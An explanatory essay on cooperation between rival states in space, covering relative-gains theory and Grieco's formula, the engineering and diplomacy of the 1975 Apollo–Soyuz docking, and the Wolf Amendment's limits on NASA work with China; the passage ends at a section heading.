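# Space cooperation between rivals from Apollo–Soyuz to the Wolf Amendment

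## Why rivals fear each other's gains from shared technology

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked in orbit with a Soviet Soyuz, while the two countries kept nuclear missiles aimed at each other. They had arranged the project so that each built its own craft and learned little about the other's. By contrast, in 2011 the US Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf, which has since barred NASA from bilateral work with China unless an exception applies.

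Some people think a narrow joint project is safe, others think a state should shut its rival out, and others think political relations decide the outcome regardless of the project's design. The disagreement now extends to frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The United States and China both build such models, and any joint work on them would again raise the worry about what the other side would gain.

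The main dates in the story are these:

- 1962: NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to coordinate work on weather, the Earth's magnetic field and communications satellites.
- 1972: President Richard Nixon and Premier Alexei Kosygin signed a space agreement in Moscow that provided for a joint docking.
- 1975: Apollo and Soyuz docked.
- 1982: The United States let the space agreement lapse after the Polish government imposed martial law.
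- 1993: The United States and its partners invited Russia into their space station project.
- 1999: A committee of the House of Representatives under Christopher Cox published its finding that American satellite companies had passed rocket know-how to China.
- 2011: Congress passed the Wolf Amendment.
- 2026: The amendment was still in force, fifteen years on.

### What a state can gain and what it can give away

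A state makes an absolute gain when cooperating leaves it better off than not cooperating would, and a relative gain when it benefits more than its rival does. If two countries pool their weather data and both forecast better, both have made an absolute gain. If one country's forecasts improve twice as much as the other's, it has also made a relative gain, and the other country is better off than before but has lost ground to its rival.

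Few governments would mind a rival's gains from shared weather forecasts. Space hardware is more awkward to share because it is both a prestige technology, whose visible success raises a state's standing apart from any practical use, and a dual-use technology, with civilian and military uses. Working on it together also risks technology transfer, the passing of hardware, data or know-how to another state, intended or not. Even without being given a drawing, an engineer who watches a partner trace the cause of a failed launch learns something about making rockets reliable.

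The launch of Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 raised these concerns together. Soviet engineers had developed its rocket as an intercontinental missile, and the engines, staging and guidance that put a satellite into orbit can also deliver a warhead to another continent. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a chapter in a 1985 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the American reaction as both humiliation and alarm over national security. A Senate subcommittee was more hopeful in 1958, saying that the knowledge and technology behind ballistic missiles could also produce instruments of peace. But knowledge and technology developed for peaceful purposes can just as well be used to produce missiles.

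The United States set up NASA in 1958 and stressed the separation of civilian from military space work. The Soviet Union drew no clear line between the two. Both sides therefore had reason to worry about cooperating, since spacecraft data shared by Soviet officials could reveal missile technology, and American help for a Soviet civilian programme could also benefit the Soviet military.

President John Kennedy made the case for absolute gains in January 1961, when he told Congress that the United States was ahead in space science and technology and the Soviet Union in the capacity to lift heavy loads into orbit, so both would benefit from working together. But these complementary strengths also give rivals a reason not to cooperate, because each stands to acquire the capability the other least wants it to have.

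Fear of technology transfer can also reduce the total gain from cooperation, regardless of how the rivals divide it. According to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, Soviet weather data shared under the 1962 agreement reached American scientists late and in poorer quality than they had expected. The Soviet side received experimental satellite communications but declined to transmit. A joint study of space biology and medicine did not appear until 1975. Hugh Dryden, who negotiated the agreement for NASA, believed that Soviet concern for secrecy prevented further cooperation. Secrecy was probably only part of the problem, since Soviet technicians also lacked the means to process the data well.

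### Grieco's formula

Realism is a school of international relations theory whose members expect more conflict than cooperation. They start from anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can make them keep their promises. Their critics in the 1980s, the neoliberal institutionalists, accepted this premise but thought states could still cooperate. They usually illustrated the problem with the prisoner's dilemma. In a version from the political scientist Steven Miller's *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both refuse. If only one refuses, that player loses nothing and the other loses 10. Refusing is the better move whatever the other player does, so both refuse. Over three rounds each loses 15, when steady cooperation would have limited the loss to 3. Institutionalists argued that information, rules and the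 expectation of future dealings could help states reach the cooperative outcome.

Joseph Grieco thought that real states, unlike the players in this story, care about more than their own totals. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), he argued that the institutionalists had misconstrued what realists mean by anarchy. Because today's partner may become tomorrow's enemy, a state has to watch its relative position as well as its own gains. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) quotes him as saying that a state's fundamental goal is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". A state may therefore turn down an arrangement that would bring it large absolute gains if its partner would gain more.

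Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value the state places on the whole arrangement, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is its sensitivity to gaps between the two gains. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even among allies, and expected it to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the matter concerns security, or when a state can easily turn its gains into power.

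Suppose that a joint project is worth V = 4 to one state and W = 6 to its partner. At k = 0.5, the state subtracts half of the gap of 2, so U = 3 and it accepts. At k = 3, it subtracts three times the gap, so U = −2 and it refuses, giving up 4 to deny its partner 6. In general, a state that gains less than its partner accepts only if k is below V/(W − V), which is 2 in this example.

For a wary state, the division of the benefits can matter more than their size. If the partners double everything, so that the gains are 8 and 12, the state with k = 3 values the project at −4, less than before. If they instead keep the original total and divide it evenly, 5 and 5, the gap disappears and U = 5 whatever the value of k.

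Lieshout found several faults in the formula. Grieco never says at what value of U a state refuses, so Lieshout puts the cut-off at zero. With that cut-off, the formula is less strict than the rule it is meant to express, which is that a state should refuse if its partner gains more. In Lieshout's example, a state expects to gain 25 while its partner expects 60, so under the rule it should refuse. Yet at k = 0.7, U is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts. No finite k reproduces the rule exactly, because U stays positive when the gap is small enough.

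His other complaint is that Grieco neglects the status quo. A state that expects a common enemy to destroy it will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. A state that is better off as things stand will stay out of an arrangement even if its partner would do worse from it. Taken literally, Grieco's formula gets this second case wrong. If a state would lose 1 from a project and its rival would lose 3, then at k = 3 the sum is −1 + 6 = 5, and the state should join. That result is odd for a joint project, but it makes sense for an embargo, where a state accepts a loss to impose a larger one on its rival.

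### How many rivals, and what a gain can do in war

Two replies to Grieco bear directly on space. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) grants that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. If each cares only about its lead over the other, no project can benefit both. But Snidal argues that the problem fades once there are more than two competitors, and that even between two it matters much less when the absolute gains alone do not already form a prisoner's dilemma.

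Grieco's formula can be extended to show why the number of rivals matters, although this is only an illustration and not Snidal's own model. Suppose the two partners still gain 4 and 6, while a third rival stays out and gains nothing. If the first state compares itself with the average of the other two, which is 3, it gains less than its partner but more than the average. At k = 3, its valuation rises from −2 to 4 + 3 = 7. Refusing would also carry a new risk, because the other two might go ahead without it.

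How far this argument applies to space depends on which states one counts. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a joint study of the Earth and its surroundings, drew scientists from 69 countries, so by Snidal's reasoning relative gains should have caused it little trouble. Yet space was its most disappointing part. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* reports that the Soviet Union restricted what it would exchange and complied poorly with the requirements for space science. All the satellites in the programme came from two countries, so only two states were competing in that part of it. Those two were still the only states able to send people into orbit in 1975, and China became the third in 2003. Snidal allows that relative gains may shape the pattern of cooperation where a few states are central. Lieshout points out that small groups have one advantage, because partners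 notice when one of them fails to perform.

Robert Powell's reply concerns where k comes from. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) traces the quarrel between realists and institutionalists to the constraints that states face, whereas both sides had usually traced it to different assumptions about what states want. In Powell's model, a state that comes out ahead can later use its advantage against its partner by force. If war would do little enough damage to be a real option, a partner's larger gain is dangerous and cooperation becomes hard to sustain. But if war would be too destructive to be worth it, the same gap does little harm and the same states can cooperate. Miller compares this to economics, where firms behave differently under monopoly and under competition, but economists do not conclude that monopolists want something other than profit.

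On this view, k is itself an outcome to explain. It should vary with how a rival could use a particular gain, so two states might sensibly show a high k for missile guidance and a low one for weather maps in the same year. This also keeps the formula from being circular. If the only evidence for a high k is that a state refused to cooperate, k can't explain the refusal. Under Powell's argument, an observer can examine beforehand whether the technology would help its new owner fight.

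Nuclear weapons may not push k towards zero, even though they make war between great powers ruinous. In Fearon's (2018) model, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, arms are useful for deterrence and for taking territory, but they also influence how states resolve their disputes. A state can therefore use a military gain to get a better settlement without fighting, so even if two rivals both expected peace, each would have reason to watch what the other learns about rockets.

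### When the gain is standing

Theorists developed most of these arguments with economics in mind. Grieco's 1990 book dealt with non-tariff barriers to trade, and *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline*, a 1996 article in *International Journal*, names the European Union as the great testing ground for both camps. Each side's gains from a tariff cut are sums of money that can, at least in principle, be measured and compared, but a docking in orbit brings some engineering experience, some scientific results and considerable prestige, which are harder to measure.

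Standing fits the formula badly because it may already be relative. Suppose a project brings each of two rivals 3 in practical benefits, but the television pictures make one look better, so that it gains 1 in standing and the other loses 1. The project then brings V = 2 to the slighted state and W = 4 to its partner. At k = 3, the slighted state values the project at 2 − 3 × 2 = −4. Losing one unit of prestige more than cancels its 3 units of practical benefit, because the formula counts the lost unit once as a loss and again, multiplied by k, as part of the gap. Perhaps governments do feel slights that keenly. Or perhaps k should apply only to gains that a rival could turn into power, in which case the project is worth 2 to the slighted state, which should accept it. Grieco's argument gives no basis for choosing between these readings.

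Whether both rivals can gain standing through cooperation depends on the audience. If only the two of them are watching, standing is a matter of rank, and it resembles the contested goods that Miller argues states can divide only at each other's expense. Before the rest of the world, however, both can rise together as the two powers able to do what no one else can. Cooperation itself may also earn them credit. According to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, American officials in the early years favoured joint work partly because they expected it to raise their country's prestige.

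Sputnik suggests that prestige can matter under Powell's test, even though a state cannot use prestige itself as a weapon. The satellite impressed the world partly because people could see that its rocket might also carry a warhead, so the prestige and the military threat came from the same source. Equal credit also may not bring equal gains. By 1975 the United States had landed men on the Moon, and the Soviet Union had abandoned its own attempt after repeated failures of its giant booster. Under the theory, a mission that presented the two as equals could raise Soviet standing and take away some of the United States' distinction, or it could leave American standing intact and earn the country a reputation for generosity.

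## Apollo–Soyuz and the case for narrow joint projects

NASA officials were thinking about equal standing before they chose a project. Around 1970 Thomas Paine, then NASA's administrator, asked his staff for a visible joint project with the Soviet Union and suggested that one country might launch the other's capsule. Arnold Frutkin, who had run NASA's international programmes since 1959, recalled the meeting in NASA's *Oral History Transcript* (2002). The staff disliked the idea. If a Soviet rocket carried an American capsule, people might conclude that the United States lacked the power to launch it, and the Soviets would feel the same about riding on an American rocket. More important, in Frutkin's view, NASA could not expect to learn enough about a Soviet rocket to satisfy its own safety engineers. He thought the Soviets would accept only a project that had "the appearance of equality",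 and he believed he was the one who proposed a docking in orbit.

A docking avoided both problems. Each country would launch its own ship on its own rocket, and the engineers would have to agree only on what happened where the ships touched. In a clean interface like this, the partners agree on how their parts meet, and each builds its own part. Frutkin never used the phrase, but people who think rivals can safely run narrow joint projects have this kind of arrangement in mind.

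### How the two sides divided the work

American and Soviet engineers first agreed in October 1970 to give their future spacecraft compatible docking gear. For the Americans this meant the Space Shuttle, which existed only on paper. The following January George Low, NASA's acting administrator, suggested trying the idea sooner, with ships the two countries already flew. The engineers then planned to dock an Apollo with Salyut, the Soviet space station. In April 1972 the Soviet side concluded that adding a second docking port to Salyut and reworking its controls would be too difficult and expensive. They offered to use a Soyuz instead, the ship that carried crews to the station.

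Nixon and Kosygin signed the space agreement on 24 May 1972. A week later NASA officials explained it to Congress at a hearing transcribed in *U.S.-Soviet Rendezvous and Docking* (House Committee on Science and Astronautics, 1972). Frutkin pointed out there that the two governments had agreed to a test flight and had also committed themselves to making later generations of spacecraft compatible.

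By then the engineers had put most of the interface on paper. *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), a history written for NASA while the project was still under way, is an American account because the Soviet side declined to help with it. It describes how the Soviet docking specialist Vladimir Syromyatnikov brought a small team to Houston in late March 1972, where engineers from both countries worked together at the drafting table. They produced four sheets of drawings, which later became part of the formal document on the physical interface between Apollo and Soyuz. William Creasy, one of the Houston engineers, joked that the sheets must break the drafting rules of both countries and probably several others. But the drawings held up well, and the engineers' five updates mostly refined details and added tolerances.

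Each country then built its own docking gear to this shared specification. The engineers fixed only what had to match, such as the shape of the guides that steered the two halves together. Each side could choose its own type of shock absorber, for example, as long as it absorbed enough of the impact. According to *The Partnership*, the Americans used hydraulic cylinders and wanted many of them, in case one leaked and collapsed on impact. The Soviets preferred electromechanical devices and feared that a pair might seize up, so they wanted few. The two sides did have to agree on the number of guides, and they settled on the Soviet three rather than the American four.

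The only large piece of new hardware was a docking module about five feet across and ten feet long, which North American Rockwell built for NASA. Apollo carried the module on its nose in orbit. It served as an airlock between the cabins and as a mount for the new docking gear, which was too big to fit on Apollo itself.

In flight, each country controlled its own ship and crew. Olin Teague, who chaired the 1972 hearing, asked who would be in command in an emergency. Glynn Lunney, the American technical director, answered that the host would decide. If something failed aboard Soyuz while an American was visiting, the Soviet control centre or the Soyuz commander would tell the visitor what to do. The two sides would agree beforehand on the likely emergencies, and each crew would learn enough of the other's language to follow instructions.

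The formal reviews had the same limit. Lunney told the House Committee on Science and Astronautics that the two countries would jointly approve the design and manufacture of equipment that had to work together. The United States remained responsible for preparing the inside of the Apollo spacecraft.

Even so, the engineers had to share a good deal of technical information. After talks in Moscow in late 1971, Caldwell Johnson, who led the American work on the docking gear, warned that each side would need a vast amount of detail from the other, including drawings and performance analyses. He considered making each country solely responsible for certain parts of the mechanism, but thought dividing them up would take as long as designing them. The teams also borrowed from each other. They started from the Soviet design because the Soviets had already invested in it, while the Americans had little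 hardware at stake. But Syromyatnikov had been working on a variation of an American concept, and the capture latches followed the American design. These contributions made the exchange less one-sided than Frutkin later remembered it, as Soviet blueprints going to the United States.

The two countries then tested their hardware together for fourteen weeks in 1973 and again in Houston in the summer of 1974. The clean interface limited the area in which engineers had to be open with each other, but they could hide very little within it.

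### From first contact to a pressure seal

Apollo's existing docking gear used a probe on one craft that slid into a cone on the other. Two ships with probes could not dock, and an astronaut had to clear the hardware out of the tunnel before anyone could pass through. The new mechanism was androgynous, meaning that both ships carried the same kind of gear and either could take the active role. According to The Space Review's *A history of the APAS docking system*, this also avoided a design in which one ship was inherently superior. Lunney gave Congress more practical reasons, saying that American engineers had known the advantages of such a system for some time and that NASA already planned to use one on the Shuttle.

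Each ship had a fixed docking ring with an airtight seal, and in front of it a movable guide ring with three broad guides, spaced evenly like petals. On the active ship the guide ring stood out on six rods. The passive ship kept its own guide ring pulled in. The docking then went as follows:

1. The active ship approaches with its guide ring extended, while its pilot lines up on a target mounted on the other craft.
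2. The two sets of guides touch and slide between one another, which turns and tilts the extended ring until it fits against the other.
3. Capture latches on the active ship's ring snap onto catches on the passive ship. In the crews' training text, *androgynous peripheral docking system*, a "capture" light marks this moment. The ships now hold together, but loosely.
4. The shock absorbers take up the remaining motion, and the ships settle into line.
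5. A winch on the active ship reels in a cable and pulls the guide ring back, drawing the ships together until the fixed rings meet.
6. Hooks on one fixed ring reach across, grip hooks on the other and pull tight. This presses the seals together and makes the joint rigid and airtight.

The crews still could not simply open the hatches and float through, because the cabins held different air.

### Two cabins at different pressures

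Apollo's cabin held nearly pure oxygen at about 5 pounds per square inch (psi), a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz's held ordinary air at about 15 psi. Anyone who went straight from Soyuz to Apollo risked the bends, in which nitrogen dissolved in the body forms bubbles when the pressure drops. The usual precaution was to breathe pure oxygen for about two hours first to clear nitrogen from the blood.

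The simplest remedy would have been to fill both ships with the same air, but each ship had a limit that ruled this out. *The Partnership* explains that Apollo could not operate at a pressure above 325 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), compared with 760 at sea level. For fire safety, Soyuz could not have more than 40 percent oxygen. With both ships at their limits and no margin left in either, the shared air would have contained 0.4 × 325 = 130 mm Hg of oxygen, about a fifth less than the roughly 160 in air at sea level.

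NASA first planned to prevent the bends by using the docking module as an airlock. A returning astronaut would leave Soyuz, close the hatch and breathe oxygen in the module for two hours, still at Soyuz pressure, before lowering the pressure to Apollo's. Lunney also valued the module as an escape route, because astronauts who had to leave Soyuz quickly could shut themselves inside and, if necessary, separate from the Soviet ship without getting the bends.

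In October 1972 the Soviet engineers offered to lower the pressure in Soyuz for the docked part of the flight, which did away with the long wait. The crew of Soyuz 16, a rehearsal flight in December 1974, brought their cabin down to 540 mm Hg and then to 510. With oxygen at about 30 percent, the approximate pressures in mm Hg compare like this:

| Cabin | Total | Oxygen | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
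| Soyuz, normal | 760 | 160 | 600 |
| Soyuz, lowered | 510 | 150 | 360 |
| Apollo | 258 | 258 | 0 |

Lowering the Soyuz cabin pressure hardly changed the amount of oxygen but removed two-fifths of the nitrogen. Dividing the nitrogen pressure in a person's body by the total pressure of the cabin they enter gives a rough measure of their risk of the bends. For someone entering Apollo, the ratio was 600/258, or about 2.3, if they were used to normal Soyuz air, and 360/258, or about 1.4, if they were used to the lowered pressure. Bubbles would have no tendency to form at a ratio below 1.

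The ships still needed an airlock because Soyuz's cabin pressure, 510 mmHg, was nearly twice Apollo's 258 mmHg. Thirty years later, Frutkin remembered the Soviet offer as a way to do without a separate decompression chamber. He was wrong on this point, because the docking module flew and served as one.

The change also made work for the Soviets. They had to modify the Soyuz oxygen generators and agreed to add an emergency supply of pressurised gas, which no earlier Soyuz had carried. The higher share of oxygen raised the risk of fire. Frutkin told NASA's interviewer that the Soviets asked for samples of the fire-resistant cloth in American flight suits, and that American export officials refused. The Soviets developed their own cloth, which engineers in Houston told him was better. All this was far less work than rebuilding Apollo to hold sea-level pressure or Soyuz to hold pure oxygen.

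### What the project cost

Dale Myers, who headed human spaceflight at NASA, estimated in 1972 that the project would cost the United States $250 million. He planned to take the $37 million needed in the first budget year from the Apollo programme and Skylab, the American space station. The later figure was $214.2 million, plus about $100 million worth of existing hardware. Whether the project came in under its estimate depends on how one counts equipment NASA already owned, such as the Apollo spacecraft for the flight, which was complete and in storage when Myers testified.

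The spending also had a domestic purpose. Myers expected about 4,400 people to be working on the project at its peak in late 1974, and the shrinking space programme would otherwise have lost many of those jobs. Skylab was due to end in 1973 and the Shuttle was years away, so NASA had its own reasons to fly one more Apollo.

### What the Soviets had to explain

In June 1971 three cosmonauts died while returning to Earth in Soyuz 11. NASA wanted to know what had gone wrong because it was preparing to send astronauts aboard a Soyuz, although the accident had not involved the docking gear. At the 1972 hearing Myers and Lunney still believed that a hatch had failed. The Americans had heard several versions, partly because the Russian term for the fault could mean either a failed seal or a loss of airtightness.

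Konstantin Bushuyev, Lunney's Soviet counterpart, gave a full account of the accident in Moscow in October 1973, which *The Partnership* sets out in detail. About twelve minutes after the ship fired its engine to come home, the twelve explosive charges that separated its modules went off together instead of one after another. The shock opened a valve that should have stayed shut until much later in the descent. The ship was then 168 kilometres up, and the loss of air killed the crew within about 30 seconds. Soviet investigators had found powder traces in the valve and matched the air leak to thruster firings that countered its push on the ship. Bushuyev also described the repairs, which the Soviets had tested on two uncrewed flights and on Soyuz 12. Specialists in Houston checked his explanation and found it consistent with the flight data.

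Ezell and Ezell treat the disclosure as an important step towards trust, and apparently Bushuyev had to persuade many people at home before he could speak. It can also be read less generously, since it took two years, NASA had to press for it, and American specialists had already judged that the fault posed no real threat while the ships were docked. Even on this reading, a project with a narrow interface led to the sharing of information well beyond that interface. Although the drawings could omit the inside of the other ship, engineers had to consider it when judging whether their crew would survive there.

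The Soviets explained the failure of Soyuz 15 more quickly, but their explanation was harder to assess. In August 1974 the crew failed to dock with the Salyut 3 station and came home after two days. Senator William Proxmire asked NASA for a complete safety review of Soyuz, and objected to risking astronauts' lives for diplomatic benefits he thought intangible. According to *The Partnership*, Bushuyev told Lunney by telephone the day after the launch that the mission had been a test of an automatic docking system, unrelated to the joint flight. According to the minutes of a later joint meeting, some readings had also gone out of range during the final approach, and the crew had switched the system off.

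The accounts of how the mission ended are hard to reconcile. According to the minutes, the crew completed the planned programme and made a planned night landing, but General Vladimir Shatalov told reporters in Houston that the flight ended when the systems turned out not to be working properly. NASA accepted that the fault was in equipment the joint flight would not use.

Later that year the two sides clashed over publicity. Soviet officials had agreed to give NASA five days' notice of the Soyuz 16 launch so that American stations could practise tracking it. They then asked NASA to keep the date from the press. NASA said it would rather have no notice than information it could not publish, so Lunney's team started tracking only after Moscow telephoned on the day of the launch.

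### Whether the design was meant to limit technology transfer

The evidence is mixed on whether this arrangement was intended as a security measure to limit what either rival could learn.

Frutkin joined NASA in 1959 and soon wrote its rules for foreign cooperation, after studying congressional hearings on the Atomic Energy Commission's mistakes in its own programme abroad. Each partner had to pay for its own part, with no money changing hands. A project had to be of scientific interest to both partners. Partners had to be civilian agencies, and a joint working group had to make sure the parts would fit together. These rules already included most elements of the clean interface, and Frutkin wrote them for every country, not just rivals.

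Canadian engineers built satellites to study the upper atmosphere, and NASA launched them. When one satellite grew too heavy for the agreed rocket, the Canadians asked for a larger rocket. Frutkin refused, and they had to pay for a redesign. Separating the work protected the American budget and made it clear who had to solve which problem, and it had little to do with secrecy.

Under the same rules, NASA demanded more openness from Egypt. Around 1960 an Egyptian representative asked for rockets to release glowing sodium clouds high above Egypt and Syria on a political anniversary. NASA insisted on sending a joint working group to the launch sites, and when the Egyptians refused, it declined to take part. Frutkin wanted each partner to build its own hardware, but he also wanted to see how they used it.

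After President Kennedy had proposed a joint expedition to the Moon, Webb (1964) gave President Lyndon Johnson six guidelines in *US-USSR Cooperation in Space Research Programs*. NASA had cleared them with the State and Defense Departments and the Central Intelligence Agency. One was explicitly about security. It called for protecting national security and military potential fully, and for exchanging nothing that touched on security unless the Soviets supplied comparable information that the United States could verify. Two others called for clear and comparable obligations, and for avoiding any project that would make the United States dependent on Soviet performance. These would favour separate hardware even between countries with no security concerns.

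James Webb, then NASA's administrator, also wanted to learn about the Soviet programme. He proposed to begin by exchanging data from past flights, because the United States had already published most of its data and the Soviets had published little. He thought significant security concerns would arise only several steps later, when the two sides compared detailed lunar plans. His report dealt with Moon projects that never took place, so it is better evidence of official thinking in the 1960s than of the reasoning behind the docking gear.

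At the 1972 hearing no one mentioned technology transfer. Lunney justified the docking module by the difference in pressure, the risk of the bends and the size of the new mechanism. When Congressman John Wydler asked about the alternative, Lunney said the astronauts would have to go outside and climb across. NASA had little reason to raise an awkward subject before a sympathetic committee, so the omission is only weak evidence that concern about technology transfer played no part in the design. But the engineering reasons are enough to explain the design.

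Soviet secrecy narrowed the project as well, sometimes against American wishes. Lunney wanted engineers in Houston to be able to telephone their Soviet counterparts directly, but the Soviets resisted. Frutkin was sure they feared unmonitored calls. He, Low and Lunney flew to Moscow and said that without a direct phone line they would advise the White House to drop the project. The Soviets gave way, and the two sides agreed on a procedure for the calls.

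Some Americans did set out to limit technology transfer. Besides the cloth, export officials refused to let the Soviets have a low-light television camera. Later, when NASA and the Soviets drafted a plan for a joint space station, Frutkin wanted it to proceed in stages, from concept to design to model, partly to avoid transferring U.S. technology. Neither side would have to start a new stage until it was satisfied with the last. President Jimmy Carter's administration told NASA to scrap the plan.

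On this evidence, the interface was clean mainly because of cost, safety, Soviet secrecy and the fact that both ships already existed. Concern about technology transfer also limited what the partners could share, but the project seldom came near that limit. Apollo–Soyuz is therefore a less general model than it may seem, because two finished ships that only had to dock were easy to keep separate. Partners in a project without such a natural boundary would have to create one deliberately, and might have to accept a slower or more expensive design to keep it.

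### Rescue, insight and an open channel

The people who built Apollo–Soyuz usually defended it as useful, not merely harmless. Lunney reported that his Soviet counterparts had repeatedly mentioned the "humane purposes" of being able to rescue each other's crews. The flight itself offered little ability to do so. When Congressman Bob Bergland asked whether one ship could bring everybody home if the other failed, Lunney doubted that five people would fit in a Soyuz. Apollo might be able to carry them all, at some risk of injury.

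The main benefit was supposed to come from later spacecraft, but it came slowly. The two governments had promised compatible docking systems in 1972, but the Shuttle did not dock with the Russian station Mir until June 1995, twenty years after Apollo–Soyuz. By then the United States was buying the docking unit from Russia. According to The Space Review, it came from the company Energia, where Syromyatnikov's team had developed a successor to the 1975 mechanism.

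Zbigniew Brzezinski, later Carter's national security adviser, had called the project a technological giveaway. Frutkin replied that the United States was likely to learn more than it gave away from any contact, because the American programme was already largely open and the Soviet one largely closed. Americans had visited Star City, where cosmonauts trained, and a launch site that he believed no Westerner except the French president Charles de Gaulle had seen. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985) also lists better insight into the Soviet programme and Soviet society among the benefits of past cooperation.

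This argument uses relative gain, usually a reason against cooperation, as a reason for it. But why did the Soviets agree if they stood to reveal more? If Frutkin was right that they wanted above all to look equal, the Americans gained information and the Soviets gained prestige, so each side could think it had done well.

The third benefit was contact between people. Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's centre in Houston, wrote in his foreword to Ezell and Ezell that the exchange of people was perhaps a greater gain than the joint flight. About a hundred Americans and at most two hundred Soviets had met directly. Frutkin remembered Soviet engineers chatting with waitresses in Houston motels and taking maple syrup home, and he guessed that what they told their families had spread. But he also said that someone who gets to know his neighbour better may find the neighbour worse than he suspected.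 NASA had done the project because the White House told it to, and Frutkin was not sure that it had been worth doing.

Scientists at a 1984 Office of Technology Assessment workshop recommended starting with modest exchanges in fairly well-bounded areas, provided that the science was solid. Apollo–Soyuz met the standard for boundaries better than the one for science. In 1972, Congressman Barry Goldwater Jr. said that he could see plenty of political value in the flight, but that NASA had yet to define any joint experiments.

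### A docking test with China

In 2025, fifty years after the flight, Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, revived the argument. In *Fifty Years Later, Lessons from Apollo-Soyuz for Today*, he proposed that the United States and China confirm that their spacecraft can dock with each other, and that American craft can dock with China's space station. A crew in trouble would then have somewhere else to go. Swope agrees that China uses civilian space technology for military purposes, so anything it learned might help its armed forces. But he argues that a docking test would involve only technology and operating skill that China already has.

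That is plausible for the docking gear, but Apollo–Soyuz suggests that it may not hold for everything else the partners would want to know. Before letting its astronauts board a Chinese ship, NASA would ask about cabin air, fire protection and past failures, and Chinese officials would ask the same about American craft. In the 1970s the Soviets had to answer most of these questions, because NASA had already published so much. The companies that now fly NASA's crews might be less open than NASA was.

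A sceptic could also dismiss the proposal as mere symbolism, as Proxmire did the benefits of détente. The rescue argument is weaker than it sounds. The orbits of the International Space Station and China's station are tilted about ten degrees apart, so a capsule crossing from one to the other would have to change its velocity by at least 1.3 kilometres per second, which is more than today's crew capsules can manage. In most emergencies, help would have to come from the ground.

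Swope's case extends beyond those two stations because he expects shared rescue procedures to become more useful as both countries send people to the Moon, where a stranded crew would have few other places to turn. He also sees some value in the symbolism of a docking test. He concedes that it could not bridge wider policy differences, but thinks it might build some trust for other negotiations, and he quotes Low's remark that anything that makes a dangerous world a little less dangerous is worth doing. The Office of Technology Assessment called space cooperation "inherently symbolic" whatever its scale, so a project that also has a modest practical use may be the most one can expect.

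His suggestion that Washington offer the test as an incentive in a trade deal is riskier, because a safety measure that depends on a trade deal can fail if the deal does. NASA would also have to satisfy the Wolf Amendment before it could discuss a docking test with its Chinese counterpart.

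## The Wolf Amendment and the case for refusing to cooperate

Before a docking test with China, NASA's engineers would have to compare drawings with Chinese engineers, as American and Soviet engineers did in Houston in 1972. The Wolf Amendment bars NASA from spending money even on planning such work, unless an exception applies. Its supporters doubt that sharing only what the docking interface requires gives enough protection against a country like China, and they would rather refuse to cooperate from the start.

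The amendment is four short paragraphs long, but summaries of it disagree about who grants the exceptions. The current version is Section 526 of the spending act for fiscal year 2026, which ran to 30 September 2026. Its wording is in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026).

### What the clause forbids

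The clause binds NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Neither may use money from the act to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" a bilateral policy, programme, order or contract for working with China or a Chinese-owned company. The clause does not stop other departments, or companies spending their own money, from working with China, and it creates no criminal offence.

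Congress did not define "bilateral" in the Wolf Amendment, although the reach of the ban depends on it. The word ordinarily covers dealings between two parties, so a project that China shares with several countries falls outside the ban. NASA has had to work out how much the other countries must contribute for a project to count as multilateral.

A separate paragraph, which does not use the word "bilateral", forbids spending on hosting official Chinese visitors at any site that NASA owns or uses. On a plain reading, NASA may send staff to an international meeting that a Chinese government delegation attends, but it needs an exception to host that delegation at one of its own centres.

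Congress can lift the ban on a joint activity by passing a later law that specifically authorises it. Otherwise, NASA or OSTP can send Congress a finding, here called a Wolf certification, that lets NASA proceed. NASA or OSTP must certify that the activity poses "no risk" of passing to China any technology, data or other information that matters to national or economic security, and that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

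Section 526 sets a demanding standard of "no risk" and does not let an agency weigh risk against the national interest. Congress could have chosen a less strict standard, as it did in Section 514 of the same act, which covers government computer systems that might expose an agency to Chinese spying. Under Section 514, an agency may buy a system if it has a plan to reduce the risks and decides that the purchase is in the national interest.

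The test is also one-sided, because it requires officials to consider what China might learn but not what the United States might gain. In Grieco's formula, even a state with a very high k accepts a project that benefits it more than its partner. Under the "no risk" test, NASA would have to refuse that project if China might learn anything important to security.

### Who certifies

Many accounts overstate the FBI's role. In his foreword to the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), Frank Wolf describes a law that required Congress to authorise an activity and the FBI to certify it as safe. The committee also describes the FBI as the certifying body, and so does the Washington Examiner's editorial *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026), which favours stricter enforcement.

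Under the statute, NASA or OSTP issues the certification, not the FBI, which only advises. The exception covers activities that NASA or OSTP, "after consultation with the Federal Bureau of Investigation, have certified". The agency must also send the finished certification to the FBI, which would make little sense if the FBI had issued it. The clause gives the FBI no veto, although an agency would find it hard to certify "no risk" over the FBI's objection.

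Wolf is also wrong that an exception requires both an act of Congress and a certification, because either is enough. His original 2011 clause had no certification procedure, so only a later law could authorize an exception.

NASA or OSTP must send the certification to the House and Senate appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity. It must describe the activity's purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time. The committees do not have to vote or reply, but their members write NASA's next budget, so the agency has good reason to drop a plan they dislike. The notice period also prevents NASA from arranging cooperation quickly. If the United States and China ever wanted procedures for rescuing each other's crews, NASA would have to certify the work long before an emergency.

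### Why Congress has to renew it

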